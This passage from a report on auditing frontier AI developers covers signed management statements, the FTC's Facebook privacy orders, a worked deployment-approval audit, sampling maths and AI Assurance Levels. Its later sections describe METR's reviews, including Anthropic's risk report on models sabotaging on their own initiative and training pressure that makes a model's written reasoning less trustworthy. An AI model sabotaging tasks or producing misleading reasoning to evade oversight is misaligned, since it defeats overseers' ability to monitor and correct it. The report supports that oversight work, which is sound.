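If managers were perfectly honest, the value of a signature would rise only from 87% to 89%, because an honest manager who doesn't know about a deployment will still sign. Better inquiries inside the company would raise it more. This assumes that managers are unaware half the time. Honesty would matter more at a company whose executives knew everything and lied often.

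Penalties for false statements can make a signature much more convincing, but they also make refusals harder to interpret. If a mistake could send managers to prison, a careful manager might refuse to sign a true statement because she can't rule out an error somewhere in a company of thousands. In the last row of the table, four in ten refusals concern true claims. When a manager refuses, the auditor should ask what wording she would sign before concluding that she is hiding something.

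A second signature may add nothing. If the head of safety's signature were independent of the chief executive's and equally informative, the two together would raise the auditor's belief to about 92%. But if both signers relied on the same briefing, they would repeat any mistake in it, and the auditor's belief should stay near 87%.

No auditor knows the real percentages for a particular developer. The calculation is still a useful check on intuition, because a letter signed by the chief executive seems like stronger evidence than a seven-point gain would suggest.

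### The Facebook privacy assessments

Facebook's privacy assessments are often cited as a case of relying too much on management. A 2012 order by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required an outside firm to assess the company's privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC did the assessments. PwC (2017) covered 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017.

According to EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy of the audit report, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" to protect users. But in late 2015, within the period under review, Facebook had discovered that an app developer had sold users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. EPIC says 87 million users were affected. Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) reported that the app had collected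 the data in 2014, before the period began. MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 data audit said Facebook's practices were A-OK* noted that it was not known whether anyone had told PwC about the sale.

*Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) criticises the assessments of Facebook and of Google, which was under a similar order. Both companies had chosen an attestation model, which relies on management's assertions. Gray, a fellow at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, argues that the result can be circular, because the assessor certifies the privacy programme on the basis of management's assertion that it is reasonable. The Google assessments covered only seven points, such as whether the company had a written privacy programme and employees working on it.

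Her best argument is that managers can't report a problem they haven't noticed, however honest they are, so an assessment that relies on their assertions will rarely find it. The FTC's privacy cases usually arise from problems that a company overlooked or did not adequately disclose, and less often from deliberate wrongdoing.

PwC did more than take Facebook's word, though. Facebook (2015) told the FTC that nine assertions defined its privacy programme and that 61 controls supported them, and PwC confirmed in a 2017 letter that it had tested the controls relating to acquisitions. The bigger problem was that Facebook's own assertions determined what PwC tested, so PwC could have tested all 61 controls carefully and still missed a danger that none of them addressed.

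In its first assessment of Facebook, in 2013, PwC warned that the company had little evidence that it checked device makers' claims about how they used Facebook data. Facebook responded by changing the standard it was assessed against, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*.

In AI audits, then, a statement by management can serve as evidence or as the standard to meet, and the second use is more dangerous. An auditor can check a signed claim that no release lacked approval against tickets and logs. If managers also write the list of controls that count as safe practice, an auditor who checks every ticket may only confirm that the managers followed their own list. A published safety framework has some of the same weakness, because the developer wrote it, but outsiders can at least read it and judge whether it is strict enough.

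### The newer FTC orders

In a July 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept stricter FTC rules, which took the form of a new order issued in April 2020. Under that order, no assessment finding may "rely primarily on assertions or attestations by" Facebook's management, and the assessor must sign a statement that none does. The assessor must also list the specific documents, samples, tests and interviews behind its findings and explain why they are sufficient. Facebook may not misrepresent any material fact to the assessor.

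The word "primarily" allows management's statements as supporting evidence, so the rule is close to ISA 580. The FTC's fact sheet on the settlement is less strict than the order, since it describes an assessor who does not rely "solely" on what management says. An assessor who based a finding mostly on managers' statements and a little on a log would satisfy the fact sheet but breach the order.

The FTC has kept the stricter wording, which appears again in its *Decision and Order* for GoDaddy, a web hosting company. The agency finalised the order on 21 May 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission issued final settlement order in its investigation into GoDaddy* (2025). GoDaddy's assessor must also state how many hours each member of its team worked. This is a crude measure, but it would reveal if the assessor had spent only a few hours reading policies.

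The first assessment under Facebook's new order was much less favourable than PwC's. Protiviti, a consulting firm, did not rely on management's assertions and found gaps and weaknesses, as MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* reported. A legal commentary, *FTC attempts end run to ban Meta from monetizing minors' data* (2023), attributes many of the FTC's later allegations against the company, now called Meta, to Protiviti's report. This suggests that the stricter rule helped, but it is only one comparison. Protiviti was also a different firm, using different criteria to assess a new programme at a company under much closer scrutiny.

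### Why the FTC still wants signatures

The order that limits reliance on management's word also requires Facebook's chief executive and its designated compliance officers to sign quarterly and annual certifications of compliance. They must certify that the company's privacy programme complies in all material respects, and that they know of no material breach that the company has not corrected or disclosed. False certifications would expose them to personal liability, including civil and criminal penalties, according to FTC (2019).

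The FTC wants these signatures partly because managers have to make inquiries before they sign. In a post about similar certifications in its data security orders, the FTC predicted that they would force senior managers to gather detailed information about their companies' security programmes. It pointed to securities law, where it considered certification under oath effective in securing compliance. In the invented calculation above, managers' inquiries raised the value of a signature more than their honesty did.

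Al Gidari, a privacy lawyer who had represented Google in an FTC investigation, defended company assessments in Axios' *Privacy smokescreen* (2019). He argued that they work well because people otherwise lose their jobs or go to jail. He also thought that regular formal audits of dozens of products were impossible. The clean report on Facebook casts doubt on the first argument, but the second is a reasonable case for using signed statements where an auditor can't test everything. That case is weaker for a frontier AI developer with only a few major releases a year.

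A signed statement also commits managers to a precise claim. If a chief executive signs a statement that the company released no model between 1 January and 31 December without the head of safety's approval, one unapproved release proves it false. He could defend almost any release as consistent with a remark to journalists that safety comes first.

It is less certain that the signer of a false letter would be punished. Facebook submits its certifications to a government agency under a legal order, whereas an AI developer might give its letter only to a private firm it hired for a voluntary audit. Some AI laws now prohibit certain false safety statements, but an auditor should find out whether they cover the letter before assuming that a false one could be punished.

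Even the FTC's certifications may involve less inquiry than the agency hopes. The chief executive has to rely solely on his own knowledge, "sub-certifications" signed by knowledgeable staff, and specified reports and summaries. He can therefore sign without opening any privacy reviews, and if a team leader has missed something, he will repeat the mistake in good faith. An auditor of an AI developer should ask for any sub-certifications behind the letter, including drafts. The auditor should interview any team leader who crossed out a sentence before signing or asked for an exception that didn't reach the final letter.

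## How does an auditor use these records together to test a safety claim?

Charts, tickets, minutes and signed letters are most useful when an auditor can compare what they show about a single claim. Suppose the chief executive and the safety officer of an AI developer sign this statement: "In the past year no frontier model was deployed, internally or externally, before the safety officer approved its risk report." The developer also provides its organisation charts, release procedure, approval register and board minutes, which all appear consistent with the statement at first.

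### Splitting the claim into parts

No single record could prove the statement, because it contains several assertions. The auditor should also check what the directors heard, even though the statement does not mention the board, since they may have relied on the same assurance when deciding how much attention to give safety.

| Part of the claim | Where the auditor starts | What the auditor checks it against |
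|---|---|---|
| The post existed and someone held it all year | Organisation charts in force during the year | Personnel records |
| The safety officer could stop a deployment | Release procedure | Settings of the deployment system, past refusals |
| The list covers every deployment | Deployment logs | Computing bills, access permissions, public announcements |
| Approval came before deployment | Approval register | Times in the ticketing system and the deployment logs |
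| The board was told the truth | Minutes | Board papers, and the results of the other checks |

In this case, a model counts as deployed once anyone outside the team that built it can use it. A new version counts as a separate deployment if the procedure requires a new risk report for it.

An auditor can easily confirm that the same safety officer held the post from January to December, because the organization charts and personnel records both show it. Her authority is less clear. The procedure allows her to refuse a release, and in June a launch was delayed by three weeks after she sent back a risk report. That delay is better evidence of her authority than the procedure is. But a walkthrough shows that the deployment system doesn't check for her approval, so she can stop a release only if someone asks her first.

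### Where the list of deployments comes from

The approval register lists 12 deployments, each with an approval. The register alone can't show that every deployment was approved, because the safety officer's own team keeps it and adds an entry only when someone submits a risk report. If a team deployed a model without telling her, the register would have no entry for it and would still look complete.

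The AUASB's sampling standard requires auditors to give every item in the population a chance of selection. If the auditor samples from the register, a deployment missing from it cannot be selected, however large the sample.

The auditor therefore needs a list from a source that the people making the claim don't control. Deployment logs are a good choice, because the software that loads models onto servers writes them automatically, whether or not anyone has approved the model. The auditor searches them and finds 14 deployments.

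The logs still belong to the developer, and an administrator might be able to alter them or run a model on servers they don't cover. Brundage and colleagues suggest safeguards against omissions, including random checks of logs, comparisons between public and private documents, and protected channels for whistleblowers. They also propose compute accounting, which means checking whether a company's use of computing power matches what it says it did. A large block of unexplained computing time could be a sign of a model the auditor hasn't heard about.

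Compute accounting is technically difficult, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to accept claims about computing power without verifying them. Even at AAL-2, the second of their four levels, they don't expect an audit to detect "shadow" systems that a company has hidden. An auditor can more easily compare the logs with invoices from an outside cloud provider, if the developer uses one, and with the list of models that staff accounts can open. In this case, neither source shows a fifteenth deployment.

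### What the 14 deployments show

The auditor now looks for an approval for each of the 14 deployments, matching them by version identifier because engineers often use a code name for a model that customers know by another name. For 11 deployments, the safety officer approved the risk report first. The other three fail:

- An internal coding model, which 600 employees could use from 9 April, has no entry in the register.
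- A preview model, which three customers received on 2 September, has no entry either.
- The developer released a public model on 14 November, and the safety officer's approval is dated 16 November.

The failure rate is 3 out of 14, or about 21%. An auditor who started from the register would have found one late approval among 12 entries, about 8%, and missed the deployments with no approval.

| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
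|---|---|---|
| Organisation charts | One person held the post all year | Whether anyone consulted her |
| Release procedure | She had the written power to refuse | Whether engineers could go ahead without her |
| Deployment logs | At least 14 deployments took place, at known times | Whether there were others outside the logs |
| Approval register | She approved 11 before deployment and one afterwards | Whether she approved the other two in some other way |
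| Board minutes | Someone told the directors that all deployments had approval | Whether that person knew it was wrong |
| Signed statement | The signatories vouched for a claim that the logs and the register contradict | Whether they were careless or dishonest |

Even if the developer later found approvals for the coding model and the preview model, the late approval in November would still make the statement false.

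### When the records disagree

Before accusing anyone of wrongdoing, the auditor should look for innocent explanations. Two systems may record times in different time zones, which could make an approval seem to come a few hours after the release it preceded, but can't explain a gap of two days. A log entry might also record a server restarting after a crash rather than a new deployment, in which case the auditor would remove it from the count.

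The auditor then talks to the people involved. The engineers behind the coding model say they thought the procedure applied only to public launches. If the procedure's wording is ambiguous, the control's design is at fault as well as its operation, but the deployment still had no approval. The product manager responsible for the preview says the safety officer approved it on a call. The safety officer doesn't remember the call, and neither of them can find a message or calendar entry about it.

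Under the AUASB's standard, auditors who can't carry out their planned test of a control on a selected item, or a suitable alternative, must treat the item as a deviation. The preview therefore counts as a deviation. The report should still say that the auditor found no evidence of approval, which is more accurate than saying that the safety officer never gave it.

For the November release, management says that the safety officer approved the report on 13 November and entered the date late. The auditor searches the officer's messages and finds one from 15 November in which she tells a colleague that she is halfway through the report. This message deserves more weight than what people say months later, because she wrote it before anyone questioned the date and had no reason to invent it.

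The minutes and the signed statement agree with the register because both derive from it. The board paper for December reports "12 of 12 approved", a figure its author took from the register. The minutes summarise that paper, and the chief executive relied on it when he signed the statement. Their agreement with the register is therefore not further evidence against the logs. The logs come from a different process, so they are the better evidence of how many deployments there were.

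The board therefore received a wrong number. Whoever wrote the paper may not have known about the two missing deployments, so the error doesn't prove that anyone lied to the board. The late approval is harder to excuse, since its date was in the register. The safety officer had entered that date herself, yet she signed a statement that approval always came first. The auditor should tell the board about this and place less trust in her other statements.

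Management may also argue that the November case was a one-off because the safety officer was travelling. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022) defines an anomaly as a deviation that is "demonstrably not representative" of others in the population, so management can't just say the case was unusual. The argument would matter if the auditor had tested a few deployments and had to estimate the failure rate among the rest, but here the auditor has tested all 14.

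### Why the auditor should check all 14

Testing a sample would save some work, but it could easily miss the problem. Suppose two of the 14 deployments are faulty and the auditor picks five at random. There are 2,002 ways to choose five deployments from 14, and 792 ways to choose five from the 12 good ones. The chance of missing both faults is therefore:

792 / 2,002 ≈ 40%

With three faults, as in this case, the sample would miss all of them about 23% of the time. To have at least a 95% chance of finding at least one of two faults, the auditor would need to check 11 of the 14 deployments. The same chance of finding a single fault would require checking all 14, since leaving out one gives a 7% chance of missing it. It makes more sense to check them all from the start.

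Sampling also can't prove the developer's statement, because the statement allows no failures and a sample without failures can only suggest that they are rare. XRB's *ISA (NZ) 530*, from New Zealand's standard-setter, describes a tolerable rate of deviation, the highest failure rate the auditor will accept in a control. For the developer's statement, that rate is zero.

If a reviewer follows the control-framework approach of Homewood and colleagues and picks two of an objective's five controls at random, each control has a 60% chance of being left out. The reviewer should therefore always include any control on which the others depend, such as the approval before release, and choose at random only among the rest.

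### Sampling from a large population

An auditor can't read all of, say, 6,000 changes to a developer's training code, but can reasonably check a random sample. If a proportion *p* of the changes had no proper review, the probability that a randomly chosen change was properly reviewed is 1 − *p*. For *n* randomly chosen changes from a large population, the probability that all were properly reviewed is about (1 − *p*)^*n*.

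If the auditor finds no faults in *n* changes and wants confidence *c*, the upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would have a probability of only 1 − *c*:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − *c*

*p* = 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*)

| Items checked, with no fault found | Upper bound at 90% confidence | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36.9% | 45.1% |
| 25 | 8.8% | 11.3% |
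| 59 | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| 299 | 0.8% | 1.0% |

If more than 5% of the changes were faulty, a random sample of 59 would have less than a 5% chance of containing no faulty ones. When a sample contains no faults, the upper bound on the fault rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of items checked, so an auditor has to check about twice as many items to halve it.

The formula works only if the sample contains no faults. If one of the 59 changes is faulty, the upper bound at 95% confidence rises from 5% to about 8%. An auditor who had set a tolerable rate of 5% could then no longer conclude that the control had met it.

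A bound of 5% may be good enough for some controls but not for others. If up to 5% of routine user reports got a late reply, the developer might reasonably accept that. But 5% of 6,000 code changes is 300, and a single malicious change could put a hidden weakness into a model. The auditor can instead use software to search all 6,000 for changes that lack a second person's approval, and then read those. A random sample of the changes is still worth reading, because the search can't show whether the second person looked at the change or just clicked a button.

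IAASA's standard distinguishes two mistakes that a sample can cause. If the auditor thinks a control works better than it does, the audit opinion is more likely to be wrong. If the auditor thinks it works worse than it does, they usually do extra work that corrects the error. Auditors can also make mistakes unrelated to sampling, such as misreading a date, which a larger sample doesn't prevent.

### Other tests built the same way

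In the search for 14 approvals, the auditor compares a record with something that happened elsewhere in the company. Gomez and colleagues list a control test for each of many kinds of evidence, and several involve the same kind of comparison. The comparisons in the last column below are suggestions and don't come from their paper.

| Evidence | Control test (Gomez and colleagues) | What to compare it with |
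|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Find documented cases in which it halted or materially changed a decision | Launch calendars before and after the decision |
| Risk appetite statement, which sets numerical limits on acceptable risk | Look for deployments that breached the limits, or exceptions to them | Test results available on the date of each deployment |
| Model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves | Check cryptographically that the tested version is the deployed version | Hashes in the test report and in the deployment system |
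| Change logs for training code | Look for unauthorised or undocumented changes | Approved change requests |
| Reports from red teams, who attack a model to find its weaknesses | Check that fixes address the root cause and not just the prompts that exposed it | New attacks of the same type, tried after the fix |
| Incident reports | Check that incidents led to an appropriate response, such as a model update | Versions of the model and the policy after the incident |

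The check on model weights strengthens the worked case considerably, because engineers may have trained a model further after the safety officer approved its report. The hashes match for all 11 approved deployments. If one had differed, the count of failures would have risen to four.

If a safety framework has never stopped or changed a release, everybody may be ignoring it, or no model may have come near its limits. The auditor should therefore look first at the test results. If two models crossed a threshold and still launched on their original dates, the lack of any recorded halt is a bad sign.

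Gomez and colleagues also want auditors to look at near misses, which are attacks that the developer detected and blocked. A log of these can show how attackers behave and whether the controls work under attack. An auditor who read only reports of successful attacks would learn little about the controls that had stopped others.

### Wording the conclusion

The auditor could report the result of the worked case like this:

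"The statement is not correct. We examined all 14 frontier model deployments in the developer's logs for the year. The safety officer approved the risk report before deployment in 11 cases. In one case she approved it two days after deployment, and in two cases we found no evidence of approval. In December the board received a paper that reported only 12 deployments, all approved. We compared the logs with computing bills and access permissions and found no further deployments, but we cannot rule out deployments that left no trace in these records."

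From this wording, readers learn how many deployments the auditor checked, where the list came from and what might be missing from it. Brundage and colleagues give a sample AAL-2 conclusion in which the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". Limiting the conclusion to one deployment is sensible if the auditor has looked at only one. A developer that quoted this conclusion as proof of a year's good conduct would be misusing it.

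Management will probably ask for a gentler conclusion, such as that the developer "generally followed" its procedure. Homewood and colleagues warn that auditors may be too positive because they want to keep large clients, and that small audit firms may face more of this pressure because one client can provide much of their income. The developer should be able to correct factual errors in the draft, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, but not to negotiate the conclusion.

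*International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, published by South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, sets out three kinds of modified opinion that a financial auditor can give. The auditor chooses among them based on whether they have found a material problem or lack evidence, and on whether the effects are pervasive. Effects are pervasive if they spread beyond specific parts of the accounts, could affect a substantial proportion of them, or are fundamental to readers' understanding.

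| Situation | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has evidence that the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion: correct "except for" the problem | Adverse opinion: not correct |
| The auditor can't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion: correct "except for the possible effects" of the gap | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion |

The same rules appear in IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), which applies to financial periods starting on or after 15 December 2026.

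A qualified opinion would make no sense for the developer's statement. "No model was deployed before approval, except for three" means that the statement is false. Almost any false claim of this kind becomes true if the auditor lists enough exceptions, so the right equivalent is an adverse opinion.

A qualified opinion could suit a broader claim, such as that the developer complied with its whole safety framework in all material respects. If the developer met 29 of the framework's 30 requirements, the auditor might conclude that it had complied except for its approvals before release. But if approval is when someone checks that the other safeguards are in place, a 21% failure rate could be pervasive. The auditor would have to find out whether anyone else had checked those safeguards for the three deployments.

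The IRBA's standard also rejects phrases such as "subject to" in a qualified opinion, because they aren't clear or forceful enough. AI auditors could usefully adopt this rule, since a hurried reader may take "compliant, subject to certain observations" as a pass.

### When the developer withholds records

In a variation of this case, the logs still show 14 deployments, and the auditor has confirmed that approval came before deployment for 12 of them. The developer refuses to show any records for the other two and says that the risk reports for those two contain details about biological weapons.

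Under ISA 705, an auditor who expects such a limit to prevent a clean opinion must ask management to remove it. If management refuses, the auditor normally has to tell the board and look for another way to get the evidence. Here the auditor doesn't need the dangerous details. The developer could black them out and show only the version number, the safety officer's decision and the date, or let the auditor read the reports on its premises. If an alternative like this provides enough evidence, the auditor can give a clean opinion.

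If the auditor still can't get the evidence and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor should withdraw from the audit if that is legal and practicable, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. Even two unseen approvals are a pervasive gap for the developer's statement, because one late approval would make the statement false. PCAOB's *AS 3105* states more directly that the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when a client imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit.

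An auditor's withdrawal could suit an AI developer if nobody outside knew that the audit had started. IRBA notes that auditors may have a professional or legal duty to report a withdrawal to regulators or owners, but a voluntary AI audit may carry no such duty. The contract should therefore let the auditor announce that it has withdrawn and say why.

An auditor who issues a disclaimer must still report known problems. The report has to give the reasons for the missing evidence and describe any other matters that would have led to a modified opinion. If the auditor had already found one late approval among the 12, the developer couldn't get a disclaimer by withholding the other two, because the statement would already be false and the auditor should report that.

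Records may also be missing because the developer didn't keep them, not because it refused to share them. In a sample audit finding by Gomez and colleagues, a developer's routine deletion schedule had removed important incident data before anyone investigated. Auditors should ask the developer to suspend routine deletion of relevant records when the two parties agree to the audit, because chat messages about an early release may be gone by the time fieldwork starts.

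### Should the auditor assume the worst?

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to make "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification. In law, an adverse inference usually means concluding that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that withheld it. Brundage and colleagues describe their proposal as consistent with established practice and cite the auditing standards ISA 705 and AS 3105.

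Those standards don't quite support the proposal. Under ISA 705, an auditor can give an adverse opinion only after obtaining sufficient evidence that the accounts are wrong. Withheld evidence leads to a qualified opinion, a disclaimer or withdrawal, none of which is a finding that the missing records would have been damaging. Under the same standard, a limit imposed by management may still affect the auditor's assessment of fraud risk, which could justify more searching elsewhere. The AUASB's rule that an untestable item counts as a deviation is closer to what Brundage and colleagues want, but it governs how auditors count test results, not what opinion they give.

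There is still a good argument for being stricter with AI developers. A listed company that receives a disclaimer can expect trouble from its investors and regulators, so it has a strong reason to hand over its records. A developer that volunteered for an audit may lose very little. Unless refusal carries some penalty, developers whose records would prove a breach have the most to gain from withholding them, because they would rather have the auditor report that compliance could not be determined than that they broke their commitments.

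Developers sometimes have good reasons to refuse an auditor's request, such as protecting legal advice or information that could help someone build a weapon, so an auditor who treated every refusal as evidence of guilt would sometimes condemn a developer that had done nothing wrong. Brundage and colleagues allow for this by limiting adverse inferences to unjustified refusals and calling for fair arbitration of disputes.

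The best solution is probably to count unexplained gaps as failures without claiming to know what happened. The auditor could write: "We confirmed prior approval for 12 of 14 deployments. The developer refused access to records of the other two without adequate justification, so we count them as unapproved." The developer loses its clean result, but readers can see that the auditor has not proved a breach. The auditor should also become less willing to accept a justification as the developer turns down safer ways to show the records. A developer has a good reason not to email a risk report about biological weapons. But if it also refuses to show the auditor the date and signature on a redacted copy in its own office, security is no longer a convincing explanation.

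## Which governance records have outside assessors of AI developers seen so far?

The auditor in the worked case could search the developer's deployment logs, compare them with its approval register and read the safety officer's messages. Real assessors of AI developers have had access to much less. When Brundage and colleagues reviewed current practice at the end of 2025, the deepest access they knew of came from tests by government institutes in the US and UK and from pilots with METR and Apollo Research, which also tests models. That access consisted of tests of the models, the models' written reasoning, a limited amount of internal documentation, one staff interview and private statements by companies on specific points. Only the documentation, interview and statements could reveal much about how a company makes decisions, and in the cases METR has described, these were mostly about the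 models too.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit can justify. Each level requires more governance evidence and deeper technical access than the one below it. They describe the cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level and length | Governance evidence | What it can detect | What it can't detect | Estimated cost |
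|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: a few weeks to a few months | Written representations, an organisation chart, a list of key staff, interviews about reporting lines | Glaring gaps between stated policies and documentation | Gaps between documentation and practice; any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate: months at least | Decision records, release checklists, escalation logs, information on past incidents, interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
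| AAL-3, high: several years | Any process or decision the auditor chooses; continuous access to internal communications about safety and security | Most concealment and corner-cutting; material misrepresentations | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Full access for several independently selected teams; unannounced inspections; interviews at short notice | Deliberate deception, including selective disclosure and small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

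At the developer with 14 deployments, an AAL-1 auditor would have seen an organisation chart with a safety officer on it and a signed statement that she had approved everything in time, and would probably have found nothing wrong. An AAL-2 auditor who read the approval records would have had a good chance of noticing the late approval in November, because its date was in the register, but would have found it harder to spot the two deployments missing from the register. An AAL-3 auditor, who follows major decisions as the company makes them, should have seen engineers open the coding model to 600 colleagues in April without a risk report.

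The paper's general list of information a company could share includes board minutes, but its description of the four levels doesn't mention them. A developer could argue that AAL-2 requires only release sign-offs under "governance decision records", while an auditor might also expect board minutes. The developer and auditor should settle this in the contract.

The paper's glossary equates AAL-2 with reasonable assurance, which seems generous. Financial auditors who give reasonable assurance have to consider material errors caused by fraud as well as by mistake, whereas an AAL-2 auditor assumes the company is not actively deceiving anyone. An investor who read "reasonable assurance" on an AAL-2 report could easily think the audit covered more than it did.

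The auditor's independence also has to increase with each level. AAL-1 requires only the usual disclosure of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditor and developer, and bars the audit firm from depending too heavily on one client. From AAL-3 up, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year if someone invested in standard methods and in ways to protect intellectual property. They gave possible dates of early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, but called both uncertain.

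### What the peak of practice looked like

The same paper called AAL-1 the peak of current practice and counted METR's 2025 review of a risk report by Anthropic among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of its authors are METR employees, so this isn't an independent judgement of METR's work. The judgement also isn't very favourable, since AAL-1 is the lowest level and the paper concedes that some other fields would not call such work an audit.

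Most assessors had less access than METR did. According to Brundage and colleagues, most could use a model only as any customer could. Developers who allowed more did so under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and rarely gave assessors more than a few weeks. Assessors concentrated on what models could do, and typically could not see a developer's governance structures or internal processes. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

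Their list of the deepest access does not include board minutes, and neither do METR's lists of what it received for its review of Anthropic's report in October 2025 and for its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A developer may have shown its minutes to someone under a confidential contract, but an unpublished review gives outsiders no assurance.

Security auditors may well have seen more governance records than any other outsiders. Brundage and colleagues note that some leading developers hire conventional audit firms to check them against established security standards such as SOC 2. The auditors can read procedures and test whether staff followed them, for instance by checking whether managers removed former employees' access rights. These audits show that a developer can open its internal records to an outsider under confidentiality, although a clean security audit is not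 evidence of who approved a model's release.

### The checklist for GPT-5

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR tested the model and asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on but could not confirm by testing. For example, a tester can measure how well a model performs with the tools it has been given, but only the developer knows whether its own engineers have a better tool.

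METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that its measurements were not misleading. Readers of the evaluation can't fully judge whether that confidence was justified, because METR redacted some details of the checklist and its specific language. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed these redactions in a reply to a reader. He said METR had also redacted longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report it had shared with OpenAI, and that none of the redactions had affected its conclusions or tone.

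The missing wording matters because "We know of no better tool" and "we asked every research team and none has a better tool" would both count as confirming the same assumption, but the second is much stronger evidence.

### The review of Anthropic's sabotage report

METR gave a much fuller account of its next checklist. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) ran from 20 August to 28 October.

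Anthropic gave METR the full text of its report, an internal team's draft review of it, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold in its safety framework. That evidence comes closest to a governance record because it shows what the company knew when it made an important decision, though not necessarily who decided or whether anyone objected. The internal review was also valuable because it showed METR where Anthropic's own staff doubted the report.

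The checklist had ten main assumptions, and Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. One was that the model had no abilities that depended on tools or settings METR didn't have. Another was that Anthropic had shared all information researchers would consider essential for estimating the upper limit of the model's dangerous autonomous abilities. This second assumption closely resembles the general representation management makes in a financial audit that it has handed over everything relevant.

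All ten assumptions were about the model or METR's access to it, not about who had approved its release or whether staff had followed the safety framework. So although the checklist was a kind of management representation, it provided almost no evidence about governance. The review also seems thin compared with the organisational side of AAL-1, since METR mentions neither an organisation chart nor any interview about reporting lines.

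METR did not publish Anthropic's answers but described how it tried to check them. It asked Anthropic to make the completed checklist available to employees, which gave anyone who knew an answer was wrong a chance to object. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, a good precaution because employees who have read the official answer may repeat it without thinking. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal chat system and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately.

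METR had completed only one interview when it published and noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is weak evidence that the answers it received were accurate. If an answer were wrong, and one in five of the relevant employees knew it and would say so, one interview with a randomly chosen employee would miss the problem 80% of the time. Five interviews would miss it about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and ten about 11%. Relying on volunteers could make detection more or less likely, since people with a complaint may be keen to talk or may prefer not to be noticed.

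### An answer that changed

METR found an error by asking Anthropic for more detail. One of METR's assumptions was about the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers can read this text to see what a model is doing, but it becomes less trustworthy if training has rewarded the model for reasoning that looks good. Anthropic first answered that this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked how much there had been, Anthropic looked again, found that it might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

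Nothing in METR's account suggests that the first answer was dishonest, so Anthropic seems to have confirmed something false in good faith. If METR had simply collected ten confirmations, Anthropic might have published its report with the mistake. An assessor with little time would probably do better to ask how the company knows the two or three most important answers are true than to add more questions.

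METR asked about four other subjects and received evidence on some of them, but on others it had little besides Anthropic's statements. Anthropic supplied estimates of how much more "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. METR wrote that it could not directly verify these figures. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance with its safety framework related to sabotage. METR was right to attribute this statement to Anthropic rather than present it as its own finding, because employees might have raised concerns through another channel.

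Anthropic's report relied partly on not having found any concerning incidents. One of METR's recommendations was that the company put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents and share them with reviewers.

### Redactions and later versions

Anthropic also asked METR to comment on its planned redactions to the public version of the report. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions and considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of the missing information affected the disagreements between METR and Anthropic. METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable. But it recommended adding a summary of some of the missing information about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model, and Anthropic added some.

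This arrangement is better for readers than a log of redactions written by the company's lawyers, because an outsider has seen the redacted text. A developer could do the same with board papers that contain commercial secrets, but less easily with privileged legal advice.

Anthropic also revised its report in response to the review. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three and nine. Anthropic had addressed many of the original issues, although some in the final version were new. Anthropic wrote that working with METR and its own internal reviewers had led it to substantially revise its threat models and had supported changes to how it trains models. This is a good outcome for safety, but a reader who saw only the final verdict would have thought Anthropic's first draft was better than it was. METR deserves credit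 for publishing both sets of numbers.

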